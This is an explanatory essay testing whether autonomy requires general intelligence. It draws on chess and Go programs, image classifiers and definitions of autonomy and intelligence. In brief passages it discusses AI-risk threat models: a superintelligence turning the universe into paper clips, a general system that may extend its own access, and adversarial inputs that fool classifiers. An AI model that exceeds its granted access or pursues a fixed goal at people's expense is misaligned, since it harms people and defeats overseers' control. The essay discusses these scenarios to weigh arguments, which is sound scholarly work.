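# Whether autonomy requires intelligence: the evidence from game-playing programs and image classifiers

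## The argument from chess programs and image classifiers

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. Since about 2015, other programs have made fewer mistakes than people in certain tests of naming what a photograph shows. These programs can work without anyone supervising them, but they can do nothing outside their task, and they seem to do that task differently from people. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this that a machine can act capably on its own without resembling people or having their general intelligence, so the dangers of capable autonomous machines will arise before human-like machines exist. This conclusion rests on several separate claims, some much stronger than others.

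A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. It plays out possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best prospects. The best-known engine is Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with special-purpose chess chips, which played two six-game matches against the world champion Garry Kasparov, losing in 1996 and winning in 1997. Engines that run on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player.

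Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. It offers many more moves per turn than chess, and programs still played it badly long after Deep Blue's victory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. Older programs followed rules that a programmer had written, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted during training.

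An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a set of categories, such as breeds of dog, types of road sign, or benign and malignant moles. Its makers train it on a large collection of correctly labelled pictures rather than writing down what, say, a malignant mole looks like. They adjust the program's settings until its answers mostly agree with the labels, then test it on new pictures. Its only output is a label, usually with a score. Any effect on the world depends on what its owners have connected it to.

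### Narrow and general systems

All three systems are narrow, meaning that each performs only one task or a small family of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many different goals in many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. "Narrow" and "general" describe a system's range, not its level of skill, so a narrow system can be very bad at its task or the best in the world at it.

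Deep Blue could do little besides play chess by the standard rules. Days after the 1997 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called it unintelligent "because it is so narrow". He noted that it could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or hold a conversation about the game. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, pointed out that the earlier version could not answer a beginner's question about chess, such as whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. It will not, because bishops move diagonally, a rule the program always followed in play but could not answer questions about. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that if anyone changed the rules of chess even slightly, the team would have to build a new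 system.

An image classifier has similar limits. If all its categories are dog breeds, it will label a photograph of a teapot as some breed of dog, unless its makers have provided for pictures that fit no category.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described all of the field's products as "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. That description is out of date, because language models such as ChatGPT take on many kinds of task, including some that were not in their training. The older programs are still useful as evidence because they are clearly not general systems, so whatever they achieved did not require the ability to do many kinds of task.

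### What people expected of chess

Several pioneers of AI overestimated what a successful chess program would show about human intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, argued in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

In *Omni Interview* (Doug Stewart, 1994), Simon explained that a chess player with 20 possible moves, each with 20 possible replies, already faces 400 positions. One further move makes 8,000, far more than a person can search. Simon's evidence was that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, so their skill must lie in knowing which few moves to examine. He believed that thinking in general consists of such selective search, together with the recognition of familiar patterns. If he was right, a machine that played good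 chess would need some of the same ability. The chess program that he and Newell wrote in the 1950s imitated a human player by responding to cues on the board and examining few moves, but it lost to a ten-year-old.

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He and Newell published the forecast the following year, as the reading list in *Philosophy of Computer Science* records, and this moved the deadline to 1968. He later told Stewart that he had been wrong by a factor of four and that it would take forty years, which proved exactly right.

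In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He guessed that the programs that could do it would be "programs of general intelligence" with moods like a person's, and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) reports that it could calculate 200 million positions a second. The result refuted Hofstadter's guess, since a program that could only play chess had defeated the best player alive. It also surprised people much closer to the subject, such as McDermott, who had told his introductory AI class only a year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best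 humans.

Hofstadter had by then changed his mind. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reported that in February 1996, when Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match but lost the match, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not. He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Simon told the same reporter that he had not foreseen that brute force, more than selectivity, would bring computers level with people, but he maintained that Deep Blue was thinking, because it too discarded useless moves without examining them all.

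The refutation of Hofstadter's guess applies only to chess and does not show that general intelligence is less valuable. Davis already considered the guess disproved when he wrote after the 1996 match. He credited Kasparov's victory in that match to his ability to step outside the game, consider how his opponent played and find its weaknesses, which the machine could not do at all. Davis expected that some later program would overcome this advantage at chess, as one did a year later, but that a reasoner able to abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive capacities than one that could not.

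Simon suspected a double standard in how people received such programs. He complained to Stewart that if you tell somebody your computer plays pretty good chess, the answer is "But can it do hopscotch?" In his view, people refused to generalise from the particular things a program had done. He said this three years before Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, and the reaction to Deep Blue partly bore him out. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Richard Korf (1997) noted that even IBM's website answered "no" to the question in his title. Korf thought IBM seemed to equate AI with the simulation of human intelligence, although Deep Blue's method of search was among the oldest techniques in AI.

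Some of this revision of what counts as intelligence is reasonable. If chess counted as a test of intelligence because people assumed that only a broad mind could pass it, then a program that passes with no breadth shows that the assumption was false, and Hofstadter was right to drop the test. The argument about autonomy and risk does not depend on whether Deep Blue was intelligent, because it requires only that the system lack general intelligence. People on both sides of that question agree that Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else.

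### The argument in six steps

1. Some systems carry out their task without human direction.
2. They outperform people at that task.
3. They lack general intelligence, and they do not work as people do.
4. So a system can be capable and autonomous without general intelligence and without being human-like.
5. A system's power to harm depends on its competence, on its reach (the range of things in the world that its outputs can change) and on the control that people have ceded to it. It does not depend on the system's likeness to people.
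6. So serious risk does not wait for human-like machines.

The first three steps describe existing systems. Step 4 follows because a single system that fits all three descriptions proves that the combination is possible. Step 5 is a separate claim about where harm comes from, and chess results provide no evidence for or against it. Step 6 depends on steps 4 and 5.

Step 1 can be challenged over the word "autonomous", which appears in step 4. Many philosophers reserve autonomy for self-government, the capacity to form, judge and revise one's own goals, and none of these programs has autonomy in that sense. Deep Blue, for example, did not decide to play Kasparov and could not have decided to stop. Step 1 is true if it concerns operational autonomy, which means carrying out a task without anyone directing or approving each action. The conclusion then also concerns operational autonomy.

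The dispute over step 2 has faded for games. In 1997 Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had expected Kasparov to win easily, thought the champion was poorly prepared and ignorant of the machine's weaknesses. But even he thought a human defeat was inevitable, whether in 1997 or in 2007, and later engines have removed any doubt that machines play better. Step 2 is easier to dispute for image classifiers. A low error rate on a fixed set of test pictures does not establish that a program recognises things better than people do, and an adversarial input, a picture altered to cause errors, can make a classifier fail without misleading people.

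Nobody seriously contests the first half of step 3, but informed critics have disputed the second half, that these systems do not work as people do. Korf thought Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second was enough to prove that it played very differently from a person. Simon and his co-author Toshinori Munakata accepted that its designers had not set out to imitate a human, but they attributed most of its improvement between the two matches to three kinds of chess knowledge that human players also have. McDermott rejected the usual contrast between blind calculation and human insight. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must build it out of small operations that are not themselves intelligent, and that the operations of single neurons look as blind as Deep Blue's. He also said that chess masters could read a log of the machine's computations, which was why IBM would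 not give the logs to Kasparov during the match. McDermott concluded that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent, and wrote that denying it really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had used nearly the same image to show that chess needs no thought. The two agreed about what the machine did but differed over whether to call it thinking, so much of this dispute does not affect step 4.

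A more damaging objection concerns how far step 4 generalizes. The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue's performance in 1996 because he considered chess a mathematically trivial game, unlike football or war, in that both players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. Searle wanted to deflate claims about machine intelligence, but his remark also limits what chess can prove about autonomy. A chessboard has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the program's designers provided for everything that can happen on it. Success at chess shows that some demanding tasks don't require general intelligence, but it gives little reason to think the same of running a business or fighting a campaign, where unfamiliar situations keep arising. Image classifiers are somewhat better evidence because they process pictures of the real world, although they only sort those pictures.

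Critics can object that step 5 omits goals or general intelligence. Perhaps a machine becomes dangerous only when it has goals, and a chess program may have none. Step 5 rules out likeness to people as a source of harm, but general intelligence could well add to a system's competence and reach, since a system that copes with unfamiliar situations can do more things in more places and may find ways to extend its own access.

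Because of that gap, step 6 contains two claims. The weaker claim, that a machine need not be human-like to be dangerous, is easy to accept, and many people who fear only far more capable machines do. The stronger claim, that a machine need not be generally intelligent either, depends on how much harm counts as "serious". A narrow program that controls something important can clearly injure people when it fails. It is much less clear whether such a program could cause a catastrophe, and the examples from chess and image recognition do not settle the question.

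### Consciousness as a separate question

None of the six steps mentions consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they leave it out in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their short answer is "Not necessarily, and this seems like a separate topic." They say people who ask whether a dog or a machine is conscious may mean whether it really understands, whether it is aware of itself, or whether it has subjective experiences, and they use the word only for the last. They define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, whether or not the system works like a human brain, and compare this to a robot arm that works without the blood a human arm needs. Their best guess is that present AI systems are probably not conscious, though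 they grow less sure every year, and that superintelligence would not require consciousness, but they say their case does not depend on this guess.

Searle said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and he asked whether Deep Blue worried about its next move. If he was right, that is one more reason Deep Blue lacked human intelligence, but its successor still beat Kasparov the following spring. Steps 2 and 5 are about the machine's ability, and Searle's objection affects only what to call that ability. Consciousness does matter to how people ought to treat AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider it silly to worry about mistreating them.

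Their answer supports only half of the argument from chess. They hold that a dangerous machine need not have a mind like ours, but the machine they fear is still a superintelligence, which could invent technology, model itself and redesign its own workings. No chess program or image classifier comes close to fitting that description.

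## Autonomy: working unsupervised and choosing one's own goals

The first step of the argument is that some systems carry out their task without human direction. This shows that they have operational autonomy, the weaker sense of autonomy that engineers usually intend, but not self-government, the stronger sense common in philosophy. Proof that chess programs have operational autonomy therefore doesn't by itself support conclusions about machines that choose their own goals, because those conclusions concern self-government.

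Five machines help to separate the definitions:

- A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a setting.
- A robot vacuum cleaner, such as the Roomba, crosses a floor and turns away from obstacles.
- A landmine explodes when something presses or trips it.
- Deep Blue chose its own chess moves, but a person sat at the board and moved the pieces for it.
- AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play, which means playing games against versions of itself.

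### Working without supervision

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, defines autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input once someone has activated it. All five machines have this ability, and so does a toaster. Scharre thought arguments about autonomy go wrong because people use one word for three things that vary independently: the task, the human's relation to the machine, and the machine's sophistication.

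He considered it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car steers itself, but a person still chooses the destination. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) adds that the person may also choose the route. Similarly, Deep Blue was autonomous in choosing moves but not in moving pieces or arranging matches. The task also determines much of the risk. A landmine and a toaster both work by a simple switch, with nobody involved once they are active, but only the landmine kills people.

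Engineers say that a person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for human input. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a person "out of the loop" cannot. A landmine has nobody in or on the loop. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner or a thermostat is on the loop while at home and, for practical purposes, out of it while at work.

Under a literal reading of the definition, Deep Blue had a human in the loop, because it waited after every move for a person to enter Kasparov's reply. But the operator only told it what was on the board and carried out the moves it selected. A camera and a robot arm could have done both, and Deep Blue would have played the same chess. Human input therefore counts against autonomy only if it includes a decision about what to do, not just information. AlphaZero didn't need even that information when it played against itself.

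Scharre's remaining dimension is sophistication. People tend to call a machine "automatic" if it responds to its surroundings in a simple mechanical way, like a mine or an old thermostat, and "automated" if it follows more complex rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some keep "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could predict directly from their code. AlphaZero qualifies because it learned to play. Deep Blue is harder to place, since it relied on chess knowledge that people had given it, yet someone reading its code could hardly have predicted its next move. The vacuum cleaner falls somewhere between automatic and automated. Scharre says that these categories have no clear boundaries.

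The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, describes a "milder" kind of autonomy, which a system has if people cede a significant degree of control to it within its domain of operation. His examples include weapons, vehicles, and financial and medical software. This definition is more demanding than Scharre's simplest one because it considers how much control people have handed over. Someone who sets a thermostat gives up very little and can always turn the dial back, and the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner gives up only the choice of where it cleans next. IBM gave Deep Blue, and DeepMind gave AlphaZero, complete control over the choice of moves but over nothing else. Someone who lays a landmine gives up the decision about who will die, so by Wheeler's test the landmine has the most serious kind of autonomy in the list, although it is one of the two simplest machines.

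*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) divides the weaker sense differently, into self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because a failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is leaving a machine free to act in a situation that exceeds its abilities.

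The landmine is an extreme case of high self-directedness with low self-sufficiency, because nobody controls it and it cannot tell a soldier from a child. A robot vacuum cleaner left alone in a room with a loose cable has the same problem, but with harmless results. Deep Blue and AlphaZero were both highly self-directed and self-sufficient when choosing moves, although Deep Blue depended on its operator for everything physical.

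Bradshaw and colleagues also note that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A home thermostat has a high degree of both qualities at its small task, but it isn't designed to measure outdoor temperatures in Antarctica. They regard "autonomous system" as a misnomer because no machine or person can perform competently in every situation, and even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task and surroundings are constrained enough. Chess, with its fixed rules, is an example of such a constrained task.

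### Scales of autonomy

Many people have tried to grade autonomy on a single scale. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car never needs a human driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted these levels to AI systems in general. In their version, a "principal" is whoever directs or controls the system, usually one or more people.

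| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A.0: none | Acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1: restricted | Performs a single automated task; the principal directly oversees everything else |
| A.2: partial | Performs a range of automated tasks; the principal must be ready to take over at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Performs most tasks independently; the principal contributes to critical decisions |
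| A.4: high | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them |
| A.5: full | Performs all tasks without oversight or control |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at A.3. They accept that it worked out and executed its strategy without human oversight, but people had to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it followed tournament protocol. They place a Waymo self-driving car at A.4 because it can navigate real roads without human control, though it may request human help in unusual situations.

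AlphaGo loses a level, and so scores lower than the car, only because the scoring treats running a tournament game as part of its job. This seems odd, since AlphaGo never asked anyone for help with a move, whereas the car sometimes needs help with driving, which is its actual task. A person started AlphaGo's games, but a passenger also starts the car's journey. If AlphaGo's job was to choose moves, A.5 would describe it better. Deep Blue and AlphaZero would get A.3 or A.5 by the same reasoning.

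Simpler machines are harder to place on the scale. A landmine and a thermostat in an empty house both do everything they are designed to do without oversight or control, so they are fully autonomous by the table's wording. But if the relevant tasks include everything involved in looking after a house, the thermostat drops to A.1. A robot vacuum cleaner fits A.4, because it cleans alone until it gets stuck and its owner has to free it.

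Bradshaw and colleagues had objected to such scales years earlier, as had a task force of the US Defense Science Board. The task force recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. It noted that a mission involves many changing functions, and that people and computers can divide each of them differently. Bradshaw and colleagues added that the levels have no consistent order, since one machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness, as the landmine is.

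Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy separately from other properties. They grade goal complexity from GC.0 to GC.5 and generality, the breadth of what a system can do, from G.0 to G.5. They also grade efficacy, a system's power to affect its surroundings, which bears on harm. Whether or not a Go program really has goals, AlphaGo gets GC.2, for pursuing one goal through a complex sequence of actions, and G.1, for mastering one task. The Waymo car gets GC.4, because it has to balance many subgoals such as safety, speed and comfort, but only G.2, because all its tasks belong to driving. AlphaZero would also get G.2, since their example of that level is mastering several board games.

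Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, at G.3 for generality, higher than AlphaGo or the driverless car, but only at A.2 for autonomy, the lowest of the three, because people had to begin each task and check the results. Language models have since gained autonomy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give A.3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that could operate a computer through a long series of actions. These scores are the two scholars' judgements, not measurements, and one of them works for the company that built AlphaGo. But the comparison does not depend on the exact scores, because a driverless car works with less supervision than an early chatbot did and can do far fewer kinds of things.

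Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to act without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can decide this separately from what the agent is able to do. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To illustrate the levels, they imagine a research agent whose model, tools and surroundings stay the same while the user's role changes. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is a consultant, the agent makes and carries out the plan, asking for the user's comments along the way. They also describe an agent that can do nothing except use a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, and they count this as high autonomy.

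IBM could likewise have reduced Deep Blue's autonomy, without changing its program, by requiring a grandmaster to approve each move. The users of the thermostat, the vacuum cleaner and the landmine are observers at most, which puts these machines at the top of the scale. Because autonomy in this sense depends on an arrangement between people and a machine, it is easy to show that a chess program has it, but autonomy alone is no evidence of ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang do not claim that every arrangement is wise, and the idea of over-trust explains why some are not.

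### Learning, self-revision and the choice of goals

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their widely used AI textbook, connect autonomy with learning. In their view, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. They write that an autonomous agent "should learn what it can to compensate for partial or incorrect prior knowledge" (quoted in Hooker and Kim, 2019, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*).

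Thermostats and landmines have no autonomy of this kind, except for newer thermostats that learn. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little if it remembers the layout of a room. Deep Blue had hardly any, because people supplied most of its chess knowledge. AlphaZero had a great deal, because its designers gave it the rules of each game and it learned to play well by playing against itself. Yet Deep Blue beat the world champion without supervision, so a machine can be very capable and operationally autonomous while depending almost entirely on its designers' knowledge.

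Wheeler builds on a richer account by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who identified three aspects of control that make an agent more autonomous. Each is a matter of degree:

- The agent's experience, and not just its original programming, has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour.
- Those mechanisms are self-generated, in that they emerge within the agent and no outside designer imposed them.
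- The agent can reflect on those mechanisms and selectively change them.

Self-generation is the least familiar idea. Wheeler illustrates it with a computer simulation of flocking in which each virtual bird follows three rules: don't get too close to your neighbours, don't get too far away, and match their speed. None of the rules is about flocks, but the birds form one and stay together around obstacles. Wheeler notes that chemical reactions and slime moulds organise themselves too, so self-organisation is not enough for autonomy.

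AlphaZero scores very high on experience. Its score on self-generation is debatable, because nobody wrote down its way of judging a position, but its designers chose the training procedure and made winning the measure of success. It scores zero on reflection because it cannot examine its own style of play and decide that it would rather play differently. Deep Blue scores low on experience and self-generation and zero on reflection. A robot vacuum cleaner may follow a path that no designer planned, which is a trace of self-generation at best. The thermostat and the landmine score zero on all three.

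Wheeler thinks that a high score on all three is not enough for full autonomy. In his view, the agent must also arrive at its own life-plan and modify it in light of experience and evidence. This raises hard questions, such as what would make a plan the agent's own and whether making one requires consciousness. None of the five machines has a life-plan or anything like one.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous machine. By this he means a machine that decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be, which Kant called giving oneself the law. He contrasts this with how engineers use the word "autonomous", for a machine that only works out how to pursue a fixed goal.

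Totschnig opposes the view, common among writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a rational agent will never change its final goal. They argue that such an agent judges every possible action by its final goal, the state of affairs it ultimately seeks. Giving up that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent would always judge giving it up to be a bad action. Only a higher goal could justify the change, and by definition no goal ranks above a final goal.

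People sometimes change the purpose of their lives, but defenders of the argument reply that human minds are the muddled result of evolution and never had a truly final goal. Reconsidering one's goals also seems intelligent, but they reply that this may be a human habit rather than a feature of intelligence. Totschnig grants that both replies have some merit. His main objection is that the argument treats what an agent wants as entirely separate from what it believes about the world. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so if that picture changes, the meaning of the goal may change too.

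Totschnig borrows an example from another philosopher, Petersen, about a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. If it has used up all the paper and all the people who might use the clips, it has to decide whether the objects it is making still count as paper clips. This example proves less than Totschnig needs, because a machine that decides what "paper clip" means has interpreted its goal but may not have chosen a new one. His other claim, that an agent's understanding of the world also affects whether it considers a goal valid, comes closer to describing self-government.

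Totschnig argues only that full autonomy is possible in principle, and only for a general AI that develops an understanding of the world, including itself. If he is right, self-government may well require general intelligence, and chess programs are not evidence to the contrary. AlphaZero processes only board positions, so it has no basis for assessing whether winning is worthwhile.

Wheeler starts from the intuition that a rogue superintelligence is a threat only if it is fully autonomous. The view that Totschnig opposes suggests otherwise. Bostrom imagines a machine that turns the whole universe into paper clips because it never revises its goal, so by Totschnig's definition it is not fully autonomous. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes an argument that, because such goals are fixed, people must find out how to specify friendliness towards humanity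 as part of the machine's goal. People who fear such a machine need not assume that it governs itself.

Hooker and Kim take a still more demanding idea of autonomy from Kant. They think an action is autonomous only if it can be explained by the agent's own reasons as well as by physical or computational causes. A mosquito's bite doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito deliberated. None of the five test cases meets it either. AlphaZero, for example, gives no reasons for its moves, although a commentator can. Hooker and Kim then argue that reasons explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are conditions of coherence, so a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. Many people will reject that last step. But Hooker and Kim agree that a machine can be independent of human control without being autonomous in their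 sense, and they consider such machines a threat.

### Automated or autonomous

One objection is that a thermostat or a landmine left alone is merely automated, so it is not evidence about autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz give this objection some support by arguing that any definition of "autonomous weapon" that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because it leaves out what people expect to be new about future ones.

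People distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" in incompatible ways. Scharre describes a usage based on sophistication, in which a landmine is too simple to count as automated and is only automatic. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, bases the distinction on supervision. He calls cruise control automated because the driver remains in active control, while an autonomous vehicle can make decisions without input from a driver. By that standard, a very sophisticated system under constant human control is only automated. Chesterman also warns that people who are not actively driving rarely stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency, so a machine may be effectively unsupervised even when someone is assigned to supervise it.

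Adam Elkus observed in *Secret Agent Man* (War on the Rocks) that writing a simple script that makes decisions is trivial, and that a naive observer would call the script autonomous as long as nobody interfered with it. He concluded that we can't infer anything about a program's intelligence from how much humans control it. That seems right, and it undermines the objection. If "autonomous" is defined as "unsupervised and intelligent", then autonomy requires intelligence only because of that definition, which doesn't change the fact that the landmine explodes without anyone's approval.

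The objection does show that the simplest machines are poor evidence for a surprising conclusion, because nobody thought a thermostat needed general intelligence. A middle standard avoids this problem. Shavit and colleagues, quoted by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describe AI systems as agentic if their actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The thermostat and the landmine fail this standard because their makers fixed the response to every condition the machine can detect. The vacuum cleaner is a borderline case. Deep Blue passes because its programmers specified how it should search for a move but not the moves themselves, and AlphaZero passes even more easily.

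### Which sense the argument needs

The table shows how the main readings apply to the five machines and what results for step 1, the claim that some systems carry out their task without human direction.

| "Autonomous" means | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | Landmine | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Step 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without human input once active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in choosing moves | Yes | True but trivial |
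| People have ceded significant control to it | Hardly | A little | Yes | Yes, over moves | Yes, over moves | True |
| Pursues a result through unspecified behaviour | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | True and not trivial |
| Relies on what it has learned | No | A little | No | Hardly | Yes | True of AlphaZero |
| Reflects on its methods and revises them | No | No | No | No | No | False |
| Chooses its own goals | No | No | No | No | No | False |

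The argument works best if "autonomous" means that a system pursues a result without human direction and through behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Step 1 is then true of Deep Blue as well as AlphaZero, so it does not depend on learning, and it does not apply equally to simple machines such as toasters. The trivial reading is still useful in arguments about danger, because even a machine as simple as a landmine can kill without supervision. Under either reading, these machines are not evidence about whether a system could come to choose its own goals without general intelligence.

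## Intelligence: skill at one task and ability across many

Deep Blue and AlphaZero both pursued a result without human direction. Whether they were intelligent depends on the definition. By one well-known measure they have almost no intelligence, but by another account AlphaZero is superintelligent. One philosopher says that even language models have none.

### Performance across all environments

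In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their mathematical version of this definition, an environment is anything an agent can interact with in turns, such as a game or a puzzle. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment rewards different things, so an agent that does well in many environments has achieved many different goals.

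Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
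- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that all the weighted rewards are added together, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

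There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They pointed out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Test-takers are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula gives the same four numbers followed by 58.

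An invented example with three environments, chess and two simple games, shows how the measure treats specialists. One contestant plays chess perfectly and can do nothing else. The other is a mediocre generalist that collects about half the reward in the two simple games and loses every game of chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess player's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
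| Press the button that lights up | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Find the way out of a small maze | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.001 | 0.15 |

The generalist scores about 150 times as high as the chess player. The chess player earns the full reward at chess, but chess has a tiny weight because it takes more bits to describe. The real rules of chess would take far more than ten bits, so its true weight would be even smaller.

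If all three environments counted equally, the chess player would narrowly win, with an average of 0.33 against the generalist's 0.30. But if a fourth environment were added in which the generalist again earned 0.4 and the chess player nothing, the generalist would lead by 0.325 to 0.25. A specialist does badly on any measure that gives real weight to enough different tasks, whatever the exact weights.

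Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about a real machine. They compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action in response to each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. They rank this learner higher because, although it would be hopeless at chess, it would benefit from simple regularities in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue could do nothing useful.

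Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but may never reach it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for how the measure weights them. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

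### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Legg and Hutter's measure depends on how well an agent performs, regardless of how much knowledge or practice its makers had to give it beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems reach the same level at the same range of unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent.

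Chollet argues that unless a measure of intelligence allows for prior knowledge and experience, developers can raise a program's skill as much as they like by supplying more of either. Much of the skill of IBM's Deep Blue came from knowledge that people had supplied. DeepMind's AlphaZero gained its skill from experience, by playing millions of games against itself, more than any person could play in a lifetime. By Chollet's definition, AlphaZero's strength at chess is therefore very weak evidence of intelligence.

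A strong human player is different because nobody is born knowing chess. A grandmaster must have learned it using a general ability that would have worked for many other skills too. Chollet concludes that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is that of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. He therefore rejects Simon's complaint, made in his remark about hopscotch, that people change the standard whenever a program succeeds. He thinks people who make this complaint credit the program with the intelligence of the researchers who built it.

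The version of AlphaZero trained on chess can only play chess, but the same training procedure also produced strong players of Go and shogi, so the procedure has some ability to acquire skills. However, it needed a separate and enormous course of training for each game, and it is limited to board games.

Chollet also connects intelligence with autonomy. He thinks performance on a fixed task is a good measure when the system is wanted only for that task, but an inadequate one when the system must deal by itself with situations its creators did not plan for, as a household robot must. A chess program never meets such situations, so by his definition it can operate alone with very little intelligence.

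One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. That seems right, because an experienced judge may be slow to pick up new skills and still show great intelligence in her decisions.

### General systems in late 2026

Chollet also devised a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must experiment to discover the rules and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

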